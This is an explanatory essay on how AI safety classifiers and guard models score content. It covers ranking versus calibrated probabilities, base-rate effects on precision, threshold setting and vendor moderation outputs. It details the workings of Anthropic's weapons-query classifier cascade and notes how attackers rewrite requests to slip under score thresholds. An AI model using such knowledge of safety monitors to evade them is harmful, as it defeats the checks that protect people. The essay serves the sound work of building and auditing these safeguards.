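# Ordinal risk scores and calibrated probabilities as outputs of AI safety classifiers

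## What a safety classifier's score can mean

A safety classifier is a model that reads the text passing through an AI system and returns a number for a defined kind of harm, such as harassment or help with building a weapon. The text may be a user's request, the model's response, or the whole exchange. Developers of large language models run these classifiers alongside their models. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes the generally available versions, which vendors call guard or guardrail models, as classifiers that decide whether a piece of content is safe and, if not, which policy it breaks. Some products use one classifier to stop bad requests before they reach the main model and another to check its responses, because an innocent-looking request can still produce a harmful answer.

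A misuse classifier screens for harmful use. A grader, used mostly during evaluation, is a model or written rubric that scores how harmful, complete or capable an output is. An operator might use scores from either to block an exchange, pick the worst few hundred cases of the day for a reviewer, or estimate how much abuse a service receives. Some of these uses need only the order of the scores, while others need the number itself to be right. A score between 0 and 1 can be mistaken for a probability even when it isn't one.

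### From an exchange to an action

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built to stop people from extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its Claude models. Suppose a user asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a toxic compound. While the model writes its answer, a linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, updates a score with each new word or word fragment. For most exchanges nothing further happens. If the probe's score passes a first threshold, the system hands the exchange to a second and costlier classifier, itself a fine-tuned language model, and combines the two results:

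z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the combined score passes a second threshold, the system refuses the exchange. In a cascade like this one, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and escalates some to a classifier that uses more. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%.

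The z values are logits, which can be any real number. Developers usually convert a logit to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a logit of 3.5 becomes 0.97. This conversion alone does not make the result the probability of a violation. Training on labelled examples does push the output towards the share of violations among similar training examples, but live traffic may look nothing like the training data. Guard models built from language models compute their scores differently. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), for example, uses the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" rather than "safe" as the first token of its output. This is the probability of a word appearing, which may not match the probability of a violation.

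A classifier's threshold for flagging content does not have to be 0.5. *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer's post on OpenAI's developer forum, shows an image that the company's moderation service flagged for violence at a score of 0.35.

### Three readings of one number

On the least demanding reading, a score only ranks items relative to one another. The usual measure of ranking quality is the area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC), which *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) defines as the chance that a randomly drawn positive example scores at least as high as a randomly drawn negative one. A ranking cannot separate items that have the same score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict and found that 99.8% of its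 scores were at 0 or 1, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold. With the false-positive rate held at 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

An ordinal band is one of a set of ordered categories, such as low, medium and high, with no fixed distance between them. Microsoft's content filters, for instance, rate text from 0 to 7, but a 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 2. Bands are easy to explain and to write rules around, but they discard detail and can separate close scores while grouping more distant ones. In sample outputs from Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, a severity score of 0.28 falls in the LOW band, while 0.31 and 0.43 both fall in MEDIUM.

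The most demanding reading is the calibrated probability. A score is calibrated if, for every value p that the classifier returns,

P(violation | score = p) = p

If a classifier is calibrated, a fraction p of the items that receive a score of p are violations. *Probability calibration*, in the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives the example that about 80% of the items with a score close to 0.8 belong to the positive class. Calibration depends on both the classifier and the population of items it scores. A single exchange either breaks the policy or doesn't, so it can't show that a score of 0.8 was wrong.

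A classifier's scores can rank exchanges correctly without being calibrated probabilities. For example, if five groups of 1,000 exchanges have calibrated scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, squaring every score keeps the groups in the same order but makes each score too low as a probability.

| Original score | True violations per 1,000 | Squared score | Violations the squared score implies |
|---|---|---|---|
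| 0.9 | 900 | 0.81 | 810 |
| 0.7 | 700 | 0.49 | 490 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.25 | 250 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 0.09 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.01 | 10 |

Squaring the scores doesn't change their order, so a reviewer who works down the list from the top sees the cases in the same sequence, and the AUC is still 0.82, counting ties as half. But someone who adds up the squared scores to estimate the number of violations gets 1,650, when the true figure is 2,500. In the lowest group, the squared score is too small by a factor of ten.

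Applying any strictly increasing transformation h to the scores leaves the AUC unchanged. *proxymate* (2026) proves this by noting that one score exceeds another exactly when h of the first exceeds h of the second, and the AUC depends only on such pairwise comparisons. A high AUC is therefore no evidence that the scores are probabilities. Rescaling the scores this way also cannot improve a poor ranking, which requires a better classifier.

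Calibration alone doesn't show that a classifier is good either. A classifier that gave every exchange the same score, equal to the overall share of violations, would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish violations from other exchanges. Menon and colleagues prove that if a classifier ranks items as well as any classifier could and is also calibrated, its scores equal the true probabilities. Developers can therefore work on the ranking first, then find the increasing function that turns the scores into probabilities.

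Language models that act as moderators often need calibration. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a set of them on seven safety benchmarks and found that their average confidence was 94%, while their accuracy was 74%. Dividing each general-purpose model's logits by a single fitted constant reduced its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. This did not change any verdicts or the order of the confidence scores.

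### Likelihood and severity

A calibrated probability measures how likely an item is to be a violation, not how severe the harm would be if it were one. Google's *Safety settings*, part of the documentation for its Gemini models, illustrates the difference with two sentences: "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, but a reader might well consider the second more severe. The documented filters block based on probability alone, so a developer who sets them to block only "high" is choosing to block near-certain violations, which may not be the most severe.

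Google's cloud service returns separate scores for probability and severity. In its example of a blocked response, the category for dangerous content has a probability score of 0.95, in the HIGH band, and a severity score of 0.43, in the MEDIUM band. Microsoft's *Harm categories* defines its levels from 0 to 7 purely by the severity of the consequences of showing the content. But its example for hate speech at level 0 is "I hate cats," which is not a violation, so the lowest levels indicate that nothing is wrong and only the higher levels grade harm.

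A single risk score can blend the probability that content is harmful with the severity of the harm. A 7 out of 10 could then mean a near-certain insult or an ambiguous request that would be catastrophic if the user meant harm, and a reviewer can't recover the two values from the score. If the classifier reports them separately, an operator can still combine them, for instance by setting a lower probability threshold for more severe harms.

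### What rarity does to a flag

A hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges a day, and one in 100,000 violates its misuse policy. That share, called the prevalence or base rate, amounts to 100 violations a day. The service's classifier has a recall of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of violations, and a miss rate of 10%. Its false-positive rate, the share of benign exchanges that it flags, is 0.05%.

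Most of the exchanges this classifier flags are benign, even though its figures look excellent. Each day it catches 90 violations and misses 10. It also flags 0.05% of the 9,999,900 benign exchanges, or about 5,000. In total it flags about 5,090 exchanges, a flag rate of 0.051%. Precision, the share of flagged items that are true violations, is 90/5,090, or about 1.8%. This means about 56 false alarms for each real violation.

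*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, gives the general formula, with π for prevalence:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

Violations are so rare that the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Increasing recall from 90% to 100% would therefore raise the service's precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%, while halving the false-positive rate would almost double it.

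The flags are far from worthless. They narrow 10 million exchanges down to about 5,000 and keep nine-tenths of the violations, and a flagged exchange is nearly 1,800 times as likely to be a violation as one drawn at random. It is just that 1,800 times a very small number is still small. Suppose a typical flagged exchange shows a raw score of 0.97. Its true probability of being a violation is around 2%. (The 1.8% is an average over all flags. If the ranking is any good, exchanges far above the threshold will do better than that and those just above it worse.)

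Tests rarely reveal this, because test sets contain far more violations than live traffic does. Hu's benchmark was designed to be about half harmful. The sets that Artificial Analysis used included XSTest, where 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe, and ToxicChat, where roughly 7% are toxic. ToxicChat's prompts come from real users of a public chatbot demo. The table changes only the prevalence of violations and keeps the example service's recall and false-positive rate.

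| Prevalence | Violations in 10 million | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5,000,000 | 4,500,000 | 2,500 | 99.9% |
| 7 in 100 | 700,000 | 630,000 | 4,650 | 99.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,995 | 64.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 5,000 | 15.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

On a balanced test set, a score of 0.97 on a flagged item would look reasonable, even slightly underconfident. The classifier is the same in every row, and so is its AUC, because AUC compares violations with benign items regardless of how many there are of each.

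Measured detectors behave the same way. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, its precision was 0.076 when 2% of cases were attacks, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the calculated precision fell to 0.004. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict a model's misbehaviour, calls the mistake of ignoring prevalence the base-rate fallacy, a term from psychology, and reports precision at a stated prevalence of 8% to guard against it. Prevalence can also change which of two detectors is preferable. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, an ensemble of image detectors had a false-positive rate 9.4 times that of a single detector. At 1% prevalence, the ensemble's precision was 0.13, compared with 0.57 for the single detector.

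The same arithmetic applies to estimating abuse by counting flags. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) derives that, for rare violations, the relative error of such a count is roughly the false-positive rate divided by the prevalence, minus a small correction for missed violations. For the example service, that is 0.0005/0.00001, or 50, minus about 0.1. Reporting every flag as a violation would give 5,090 cases a day when there are 100.

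A single false-positive rate also averages over benign exchanges that differ in how likely they are to be flagged. Experts who checked the false positives in that study found that most were close to the policy line and few were plainly harmless. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that their probe, used alone, flagged benign scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. The same classifier could therefore flag more than 0.05% of benign traffic on a service popular with chemists, and its precision there could be below 1.8%, even with the same number of real violations.

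### Two uses of "calibrated"

"Calibrated" can describe scores that match observed frequencies, but developers of safety classifiers also use it for thresholds set to produce a chosen refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues write that they calibrated their thresholds to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and a chatbot. A developer does this by scoring every conversation in the reference sample, sorting the scores and putting the threshold where one conversation in a thousand lies above it. With 10,000 conversations, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score, which might be 0.62.

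The procedure uses only the ranking of conversations, not labels showing which were violations, so it cannot show that a score of 0.62 means a 62% chance of a violation. Squaring all the scores would move the threshold from 0.62 to about 0.38 and leave the same ten conversations above it. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) uses a related method to compare guard models, setting each model's threshold at the lowest score that flags no more than 5% of safe items. This method requires labels and fixes a false-positive rate on the test set, but it doesn't check whether the scores are accurate as probabilities.

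A threshold set like this guarantees the refusal rate only on the reference sample. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but on production traffic one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

OpenAI has used "calibration" in two senses for its moderation scores. Early documentation, quoted in the forum post *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, told developers not to interpret the scores as probabilities. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) then announced "calibrated scores" that more accurately represent the probability of a policy violation, meaning that they better match how often violations occur. OpenAI's current guide calls the scores the model's confidence and warns that custom policies built on them "may need recalibration" when the underlying model changes, meaning that developers may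 have to choose new cut-offs. Calibration in the first sense also depends on prevalence, so scores that match the frequency of violations in one body of traffic will be too high at a service where violations are a hundred times rarer.

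## Choosing the output to suit the decision

Calibrating a classifier takes labelled data and regular upkeep, and several common decisions don't require a probability. An operator should therefore first work out whether the decision they face needs one.

### Filling a review queue

Suppose a safety team can read 300 exchanges a day, and that it is looking for one kind of violation, with all instances equally serious. On average, the team will find the most violations by reading the 300 exchanges most likely to be violations. To choose them, it only needs the exchanges ranked by likelihood. Bands alone are not enough, because if 1,200 exchanges land in the top band, the team still has to choose which 300 to read.

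Items on a large platform are rarely equally serious. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) lists virality, severity of harm and likelihood of violation among the factors that order its review queue, and Meta's transparency site gives the same three. An appendix to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) on Meta's practice adds the time a review takes. Other things being equal, a case that takes twice as long to review should be twice as likely to be a violation to get the same priority, and a ranking can't show whether it is.

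If the classifier decides every case the team doesn't read, reviewing near-certain violations is a poor use of time, because the reviewer will usually agree with the classifier. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) compared ordering comments for review by toxicity with ordering them by the model's uncertainty. Ordering by uncertainty scored more than 30 percentage points higher on a measure of how efficiently the system used human decisions.

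Ordering cases by uncertainty requires knowing which score corresponds to even odds, and a ranking by likelihood alone doesn't provide that. In the earlier example of five groups, the group with a calibrated score of 0.5 is the most uncertain. Squaring the scores turns 0.7 into 0.49, so a queue sorted by closeness to 0.5 would start with the wrong group.

### Blocking under a false-positive limit

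An operator may decide to block as many violations as possible while blocking no more than a set share of benign exchanges, such as 0.1%. Statisticians call this a Neyman–Pearson problem, after the two who solved its counterpart in hypothesis testing. Blocking any kind of exchange stops some violations and some benign exchanges, so the operator should start with the kinds that contain the most violations per benign exchange and continue until it reaches the limit.

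For an exchange x, that rate of return is the likelihood ratio, P(x | violation) / P(x | benign). By Bayes' rule it is tied to the probability p that x is a violation, with π again standing for prevalence:

p / (1 − p) = π / (1 − π) × P(x | violation) / P(x | benign)

Prevalence multiplies the odds of every exchange by the same factor, so ranking exchanges by p gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood ratio. The best rule is therefore a cut-off on p, as in the review *Imbalanced classification* (2020), and the corresponding cut-off on any increasing function of p blocks the same exchanges. The operator doesn't need calibrated scores or the prevalence.

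To set the threshold, the operator needs a sample of benign exchanges that resembles live traffic. The obvious method, which Anthropic used with WildChat, is to choose the threshold that 0.1% of the sample scores above. The true false-positive rate then exceeds the 0.1% limit about half the time, because the sample's highest scores may by chance be lower than those of benign traffic in general. Tong, Feng and Li demonstrated this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), using 1,000 simulated datasets and a limit of 5%. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true false-positive rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

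Their remedy is to set the threshold somewhat higher, by an amount that can be calculated. If m of the n benign exchanges in the sample score above the threshold, then the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds a limit α is at most

Σ (from j = 0 to m) C(n, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. With 10,000 benign exchanges and a limit of 0.1%, the obvious threshold leaves ten exchanges above it, and the formula gives a 58% chance of exceeding the limit. Leaving only four above it brings the chance down to about 3%. The price is some recall.

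The benign sample must also be large enough. Even a threshold at the highest benign score can't ensure, with confidence 1 − δ, that the false-positive rate is at most α unless the sample size n is at least log δ / log(1 − α). Tong and colleagues put the minimum at 59 for a 5% limit and 95% confidence. For a 0.1% limit at the same confidence, the formula gives 2,995.

The guarantee assumes that the sample and live traffic come from the same distribution. This can't be taken for granted, since Anthropic's refusal rates shifted between WildChat and production. The guarantee also assumes that the sample is benign. If one exchange in 1,000 is a violation, an unlabelled sample of 10,000 contains about ten, enough to use up the flags that the operator allowed for false positives. The threshold is then set too high, and the classifier misses violations it could have caught. This problem almost disappears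 if only one exchange in 100,000 is a violation.

A false-positive limit does not establish whether the blocks are worth making. The operator can set the threshold without any labelled violations, but then does not know the classifier's recall at that threshold.

### Blocking when the expected harm exceeds the cost

Answering that takes costs and a probability. Let C_false be the cost of blocking a benign exchange and C_miss the cost of allowing a violation, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If an exchange has probability p of being a violation, blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false and allowing it has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

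p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Collecting the terms in p gives

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false block and a miss are equally bad, the threshold for blocking is 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false block, the threshold is 0.01. For example, if 100 exchanges each have a 0.01 probability of being harmful, blocking them all causes about 99 false blocks and allowing them all causes about one miss, so the two choices are equally bad.

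The rule comes from decision theory's principle of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. Elkan (2001) set out the rule for classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and pointed out that it may be right to act as if an exchange were a violation even when it is probably benign. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so an operator can measure them in any unit.

The costs do have to be measured from the same baseline. Elkan's example of a mistake is a widely used credit dataset whose published costs include the profit lost by refusing a good customer but omit the profit earned by accepting one. This is harmless when comparing two actions for one customer, but the totals don't match the bank's accounts. An AI developer could make the opposite mistake by counting lost revenue as a cost of a false block and the same revenue as a gain from an allowed exchange, which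 doubles the apparent cost of a false block.

The service in the earlier example makes 5,000 false flags and 90 correct ones a day. At the 99-to-1 ratio, blocking everything it flags causes 5,000 units of harm through false blocks and prevents 8,910 units by stopping violations. Blocking therefore prevents more harm than it causes on average, even though 98% of the blocks are mistakes. But the flags just above the threshold may well have less than a 1% probability of being correct, and acting on those causes more harm than it prevents.

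This rule requires a calibrated probability. An operator who applied the 0.01 threshold to the service's raw scores, where 0.97 corresponds to about a 2% chance of a violation, would block many exchanges that are almost certainly not violations.

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, measured how often this kind of trust goes wrong. Across six datasets of moderation, safety and document-filtering decisions, they capped the share of violations among the items that a system lets through. If the scores were calibrated, the cap could serve as the threshold, because every item scoring below 0.05 would have less than a 5% chance of being a violation, and on average fewer than 5% of those items would be violations. In practice, simple ways of choosing the threshold exceeded the cap in roughly half of the settings, while a method that tests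 thresholds on labelled data exceeded it in 7.8%. This method doesn't assume that the scores are probabilities. It works through a list of thresholds fixed in advance and accepts one only if the labelled items below it include so few violations that a true share above the cap would be unlikely.

A cap of this kind suits their test sets, where between 44% and 67% of items were positive, but it does not constrain a system when misuse is rare. If one exchange in 100,000 is a violation, a system that allows everything already meets a 5% cap.

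#### When a labelled sample can replace the probability

If the cost ratio is fixed, the operator can also skip calibration, try each possible threshold on labelled data and keep the one whose errors have the lowest total cost. Elkan recommended finding the threshold empirically for a common type of classifier that ranks well but gives probabilities that are too extreme. *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive* (Sheng and Ling, 2006) compared this search with the theoretical threshold on 12 small datasets. The search gave a lower total cost on nine and tied on one.

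This works for one ratio at a time. The labelled data must also contain violations at the rate found in live traffic, or be reweighted to that rate. Without reweighting, a balanced test set makes misses seem far more common than they are, which pushes the threshold too low.

A probability becomes much more useful when the consequences of a decision differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit-card example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent transaction and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It earns 2% of the transaction's value by approving a legitimate one and loses the full value by approving a fraudulent one. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 transaction when the chance of fraud exceeds 15.5%, but a $10,000 transaction when it exceeds 2.1%. The same calibrated model works for both amounts and every amount in between. An AI developer is in a similar position if wrongly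 blocking a hospital does more harm than wrongly blocking an anonymous free account.

The same calculation can determine which classifier to use. Hu weighted the false alarms and misses of several language models acting as moderators and found that no model had the lowest total loss in every setting. When 1% of content was harmful and a miss counted ten times as much as a false alarm, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest loss because it raised so few false alarms, even though it missed 54% of harmful items. If a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, the same published error rates give OLMo-2-7B more than twice the loss of Qwen2.5-32B.

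### Comparing different harms

A reviewer has time for only one of two cases. The first is an ambiguous request with a 0.02 probability of seeking help with a pathogen, which would cause 1,000 units of harm. The second has a 0.6 probability of being harassment, which would cause 5 units. Multiplying probability by harm gives expected harms of 20 and 3, so the pathogen request comes first.

The ranking needs to use both probability and severity. Sorting by probability alone puts the harassment first, while sorting by severity alone puts every possible pathogen request ahead of it, even one with a probability of 0.001 and an expected harm of only 1.

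The severity units needn't be precise. In this example, the pathogen request ranks above the harassment as long as its harm is more than 30 times as great, since 0.6 is 30 times 0.02. Many people who would never agree on "1,000" could agree on that. The small probability needs to be more accurate. If 0.02 should have been 0.002, the expected harm drops to 2 and the order reverses, so errors that look trivial on a calibration plot can matter greatly for the most severe categories.

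Severity needs a scale with meaningful ratios. Suppose the developer grades severity from 1 to 10, giving the pathogen request a 10 and the harassment a 2. Multiplying probability by severity now gives 0.2 for the pathogen request and 1.2 for the harassment, so the harassment ranks higher because the grades reduce a 200-fold difference in harm to a five-fold one. Multiplying a probability by an ordinal severity level, such as those in Microsoft's content filters, can misrank cases in the same way.

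An operator who can't put numbers on severity can give each category of harm its own queue and reviewers, so that each queue needs only a ranking. The operator still trades harms off against each other when deciding how many reviewers each queue gets, but this makes the trade-off harder to see.

### Estimating how much abuse there is

If scores are calibrated, their sum over all exchanges estimates the number of violations, which is why squaring them in the earlier example made the total too low. For this estimate, the scores only have to be right on average across the traffic being counted, because overstatements at one score level can cancel understatements at another.

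*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) shows how poor calibration affects different uses of a model's probabilities. Rafe and Das used Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of questions instead of writing text, to find out what Texas police officers had recorded in their written accounts of crashes, such as whether a driver had fallen asleep or used a phone. They checked the results against 2,416 human judgments. Jev's average probability was 4.8%, while the true rate, weighted to the whole population, was 2.7%. Summing the probabilities to estimate the number of cases would have overcounted by about 80%, but using them to rank accounts for review would have worked just as well.

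Rare events were also a problem, because Jev returned probabilities in steps of 0.01 and never returned zero in 2.4 million answers. For mentions of pregnancy, the average probability was 1.18%, but only 0.12% of accounts scored above 0.5. Accounts at the 0.01 minimum contributed four-fifths of the summed probability. If a service had 10 million exchanges a day and 100 violations, the probabilities from a classifier with the same minimum would add up to at least 100,000 violations, however well it ranked the exchanges.

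Summed scores also underestimate increases in abuse. For example, a classifier might be calibrated when 1% of exchanges are violations, with an average score of 0.40 on violations and about 0.006 on benign exchanges. If the share of violations doubles and nothing else changes, the average score across all exchanges rises from about 0.01 to only 0.014, not 0.02. Each extra violation adds an average of 0.40 to the sum when it should add 1, and the total was right before only because small scores on benign exchanges made up the difference. An operator who wants to detect a surge therefore needs fresh labels or a correction for the change in prevalence.

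### Combining and replacing classifiers

Large moderation systems run many classifiers, and rules that combine their scores depend on the scores sharing a scale. If 0.9 from a weapons classifier corresponds to a 2% chance of a violation and 0.4 from a harassment classifier corresponds to 60%, a rule that acts on the highest score would pick the weapons score, even though a harassment violation is far more likely. *Top K Ranking for Multi-Armed Bandit with Noisy Evaluations* (2021), which models content review at a social media company, treats calibration of each classifier as essential before the company merges the scores into one. According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*, Meta combines the outputs of many models into a single score and keeps recalibrating it as new trends appear.

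Scores can share a common scale without being probabilities. For example, the weighted sum of logits in Anthropic's cascade can work without calibration because the system uses it to make a single decision, with a threshold chosen on the same scale as the sum.

A score that combines calibrated classifiers is not necessarily calibrated itself. Suppose one exchange in 1,000 is a violation, and two calibrated classifiers each give an exchange a probability of 0.1. If both rely on the same suspicious phrase, the second adds no information and the combined probability should still be 0.1. If their evidence is independent, each multiplies the odds by 111, and together they imply a probability of about 0.92. Averaging the two gives 0.1 in both cases, which is too low in the second. The developer has to test the combined score to find out where between these extremes the correct probability lies.

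Developers face a similar question when they replace a classifier, because the new one may distribute its scores differently and dozens of rules may refer to the old scores. They can rescale the new scores so that the same share of traffic falls above each old threshold, which requires no labelled data and keeps reviewers' workload steady. But if the new classifier is better, exchanges above a given threshold are now more likely to be violations, and a rule that weighs missed violations against wrongful blocks should block more or fewer exchanges than before. With calibrated probabilities, a rule such as "block above 0.01" still blocks exchanges with more than a 1% chance of being violations, but the workload changes. The better choice depends on whether the rule was meant to limit workload or to balance the two kinds of error.

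### The case for ordinal outputs

For the rarest kinds of misuse, there may be almost no data for calibrating a score. At a prevalence of one in 100,000, a random sample of 100,000 exchanges contains about one violation. Even if a developer labels 1,000 exchanges that all scored 0.01 and finds exactly ten violations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. A developer who sets the blocking threshold at that score could therefore be treating a missed violation as anywhere from about 54 to about 207 times as bad as blocking a harmless exchange.

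Developers can make better use of limited labelling time by using scores to choose which examples to label. Rafe and Das did this and cut Jev's calibration error by a factor of 3.3 with about three and a half hours of work per person. But only 11 of their 16 questions had the 20 positive examples they required to fit a separate correction. Avoiding probabilities wouldn't have solved the shortage of examples for the other five. When they instead adjusted the decision threshold for each question, two questions with five positive examples each appeared to improve dramatically, but the chosen thresholds turned out to be fitted to noise. Risk bands also need labelled violations if their boundaries are meant to separate real levels of risk. Setting a threshold on benign traffic is the method that doesn't require them.

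Contested labels are a deeper problem, because if three of five trained reviewers call an exchange a violation, it's unclear what a probability of violation would mean. Rafe and Das dropped cases on which their coders couldn't agree, so their accuracy figures cover only the cases that people find clear. A safety team has to score ambiguous cases too, and it can do so by defining the probability as the chance that a randomly chosen trained reviewer would find a violation. A score of 0.6 is then sensible for the exchange above and shows that reviewers disagree, whereas "medium" could mean either that they disagree or that they all see a minor offence.

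People may trust a score of 0.73 more than the evidence warrants because it looks like a precise measurement. The label "high" implies less precision. If the organisation has only three responses, such as allowing, warning and blocking, three bands may be all it can use. The developer can still give each band a checkable meaning by attaching a tested range to it, for instance by defining "high" as a 10% to 50% chance of a violation.

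Attackers make any probability less reliable because they change the traffic it describes. If someone rewrites a harmful request until it scores 0.01, the new request is unlike the past exchanges with that score, of which 1% were harmful. Detailed scores can help attackers do this by showing whether each small edit lowered the score. These are good reasons to hide scores from users, but not to use bands inside the system, because an attacker who pushes a request from 0.6 to 0.01 also moves it from "high" to "low" and to the bottom of the ranking.

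### The case for probabilities

An operator who blocks requests with a calibrated probability of harm above 0.01 is treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false block, and a colleague can dispute that figure. A threshold on an uncalibrated score also implies a ratio, but nobody knows what it is. Even with calibrated probabilities, the estimates of harm may be guesswork. No one can say with any confidence how much harm comes from giving a would-be attacker one useful answer about a pathogen, while a company can count its false blocks and decide how many it will tolerate. In such a case it makes sense to set the limit on false blocks first, then estimate the probability at the resulting threshold and check whether the implied ratio is defensible. Treating a missed weapons request as only five times as bad as a false block, for example, would not be defensible.

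Probabilities can also be compared across categories, models and vendors, but only if they are all calibrated on the traffic in question. A vendor's general assurance doesn't establish this. Messoudi and Mansar found that Jev's calibration error was 0.034 on one moderation dataset, 0.183 on another and 0.29 on a document-search dataset.

Finally, an auditor can test a probability. An outsider with access to a sample can check a developer's claim that exchanges scored 0.2 are violations a fifth of the time, but there is no equivalent test for an undefined "medium". This is probably the best argument for probabilities in a system that others have to trust, though much depends on which test the auditor runs.

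### Why good average calibration doesn't settle individual decisions

Calibration error is an average over all traffic, nearly all of which is harmless and scores close to zero. Suppose the example service's scores are perfect except on the 0.051% of exchanges that it flags, where the scores average 0.97 but only 1.8% of the exchanges are harmful. The overall calibration error is 0.00051 × 0.95, or about 0.0005. An auditor who saw only that figure would conclude that the classifier was very well calibrated, even though its scores on flagged exchanges are on average more than 50 times too high. The auditor should therefore test calibration among exchanges with scores near the threshold.

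Even when scores near the threshold are accurate on average, individual decisions can depend on which model is used. Two calibrated models that draw on different evidence may give the same exchange 0.008 and 0.012, which lead to opposite verdicts at a threshold of 0.01. In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability*, Cavus (2026) trained up to 20 models on each of nine credit-risk datasets and compared those of similar quality. When the models were on average more than 90% confident about a case, they almost always agreed. Close to the threshold, between 50% and 80% of them disagreed with the best model. Cavus counted models as similar if their AUC was within 5% of the best, which is a generous margin, so some of the disagreement probably came from worse models.

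Recalibration doesn't reliably help. It reduced disagreement where the original scores were poorly calibrated, but it increased both calibration error and disagreement on two small datasets whose models were already well calibrated. For those datasets, Cavus fitted the adjustment to only 200 to 264 cases.

This instability has little average effect on the operator's total costs when verdicts flip near a cost-based threshold, because blocking and allowing have the same expected cost at that threshold. It matters more to the person blocked, who might have kept access if the company had deployed a different, equally good model. An operator can measure the instability by retraining the classifier and counting how many verdicts change, and can send the unstable cases to reviewers.

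### The least output that each decision needs

| Decision | Minimum sufficient output | What else the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fill a fixed review queue with equally serious items that take equal time | Ranking by likelihood | A way to break ties |
| Send the most uncertain items to reviewers | Ranking by uncertainty | The score that corresponds to even odds |
| Choose among a few standard responses | Ordinal bands | A tested definition of each band |
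| Block under a false-positive limit | Ranking by likelihood | A benign sample that resembles live traffic |
| Block at one fixed cost ratio | Ranking by likelihood | Labelled data, weighted to live prevalence, to find the cut-off |
| Block when costs vary between cases | Calibrated probability | The costs of both errors in each case |
| Compare different kinds of harm | Calibrated probability and a separate severity | A severity scale with meaningful ratios |
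| Estimate prevalence by summing scores | Scores that are right on average for the traffic counted | Fresh labels when prevalence may have changed |
| Combine several classifiers | Scores on a common scale | A test of the combined score |
| Replace a classifier but keep its flag rates | Ranking by likelihood | Recent traffic scored by both classifiers |
| Replace a classifier but keep cost-based rules | Calibrated probability | A calibration check on the new classifier near each threshold |

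## What moderation services and guard models return

The vendor of a classifier decides whether it returns a likelihood, a severity or only a verdict, and the operator who buys it rarely has a choice. The table lists what some widely used products return. The first five rows cover hosted services, and the last two cover open-weight guard models, which anyone can download and run.

| Product | Likelihood | Severity | Who sets the cut-off |
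|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Moderation API | Score from 0 to 1 per category | None | OpenAI, for its own flags; the developer can set others |
| Google's Gemini API | Four bands, used for blocking | None | The developer, by choosing a band |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Score from 0 to 1 and four bands | Score from 0 to 1 and four bands | The developer, by choosing a band |
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | None | Four or eight levels | The developer, by choosing a level |
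| Jigsaw's Perspective API | Score from 0 to 1 per attribute | None | The developer |
| Llama Guard, Granite Guardian | Token probabilities, if the operator extracts them | None | The operator; by default, the likelier label wins |
| Qwen3Guard | Safe, controversial or unsafe | None, although its makers call the labels severity levels | The operator, by deciding how to treat "controversial" |

### OpenAI's Moderation API

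OpenAI launched its free moderation service in 2022. It returns one overall flag for each item, plus a flag and a score for each of 13 categories, such as harassment or instructions for self-harm. OpenAI at first told developers not to read the scores as probabilities, but it called those of its September 2024 model calibrated. It also promised that the new scores would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models." Its current guide warns that custom rules based on the scores may need recalibration. The two statements are compatible, because scores could be steadier than before and still change enough to affect a custom rule.

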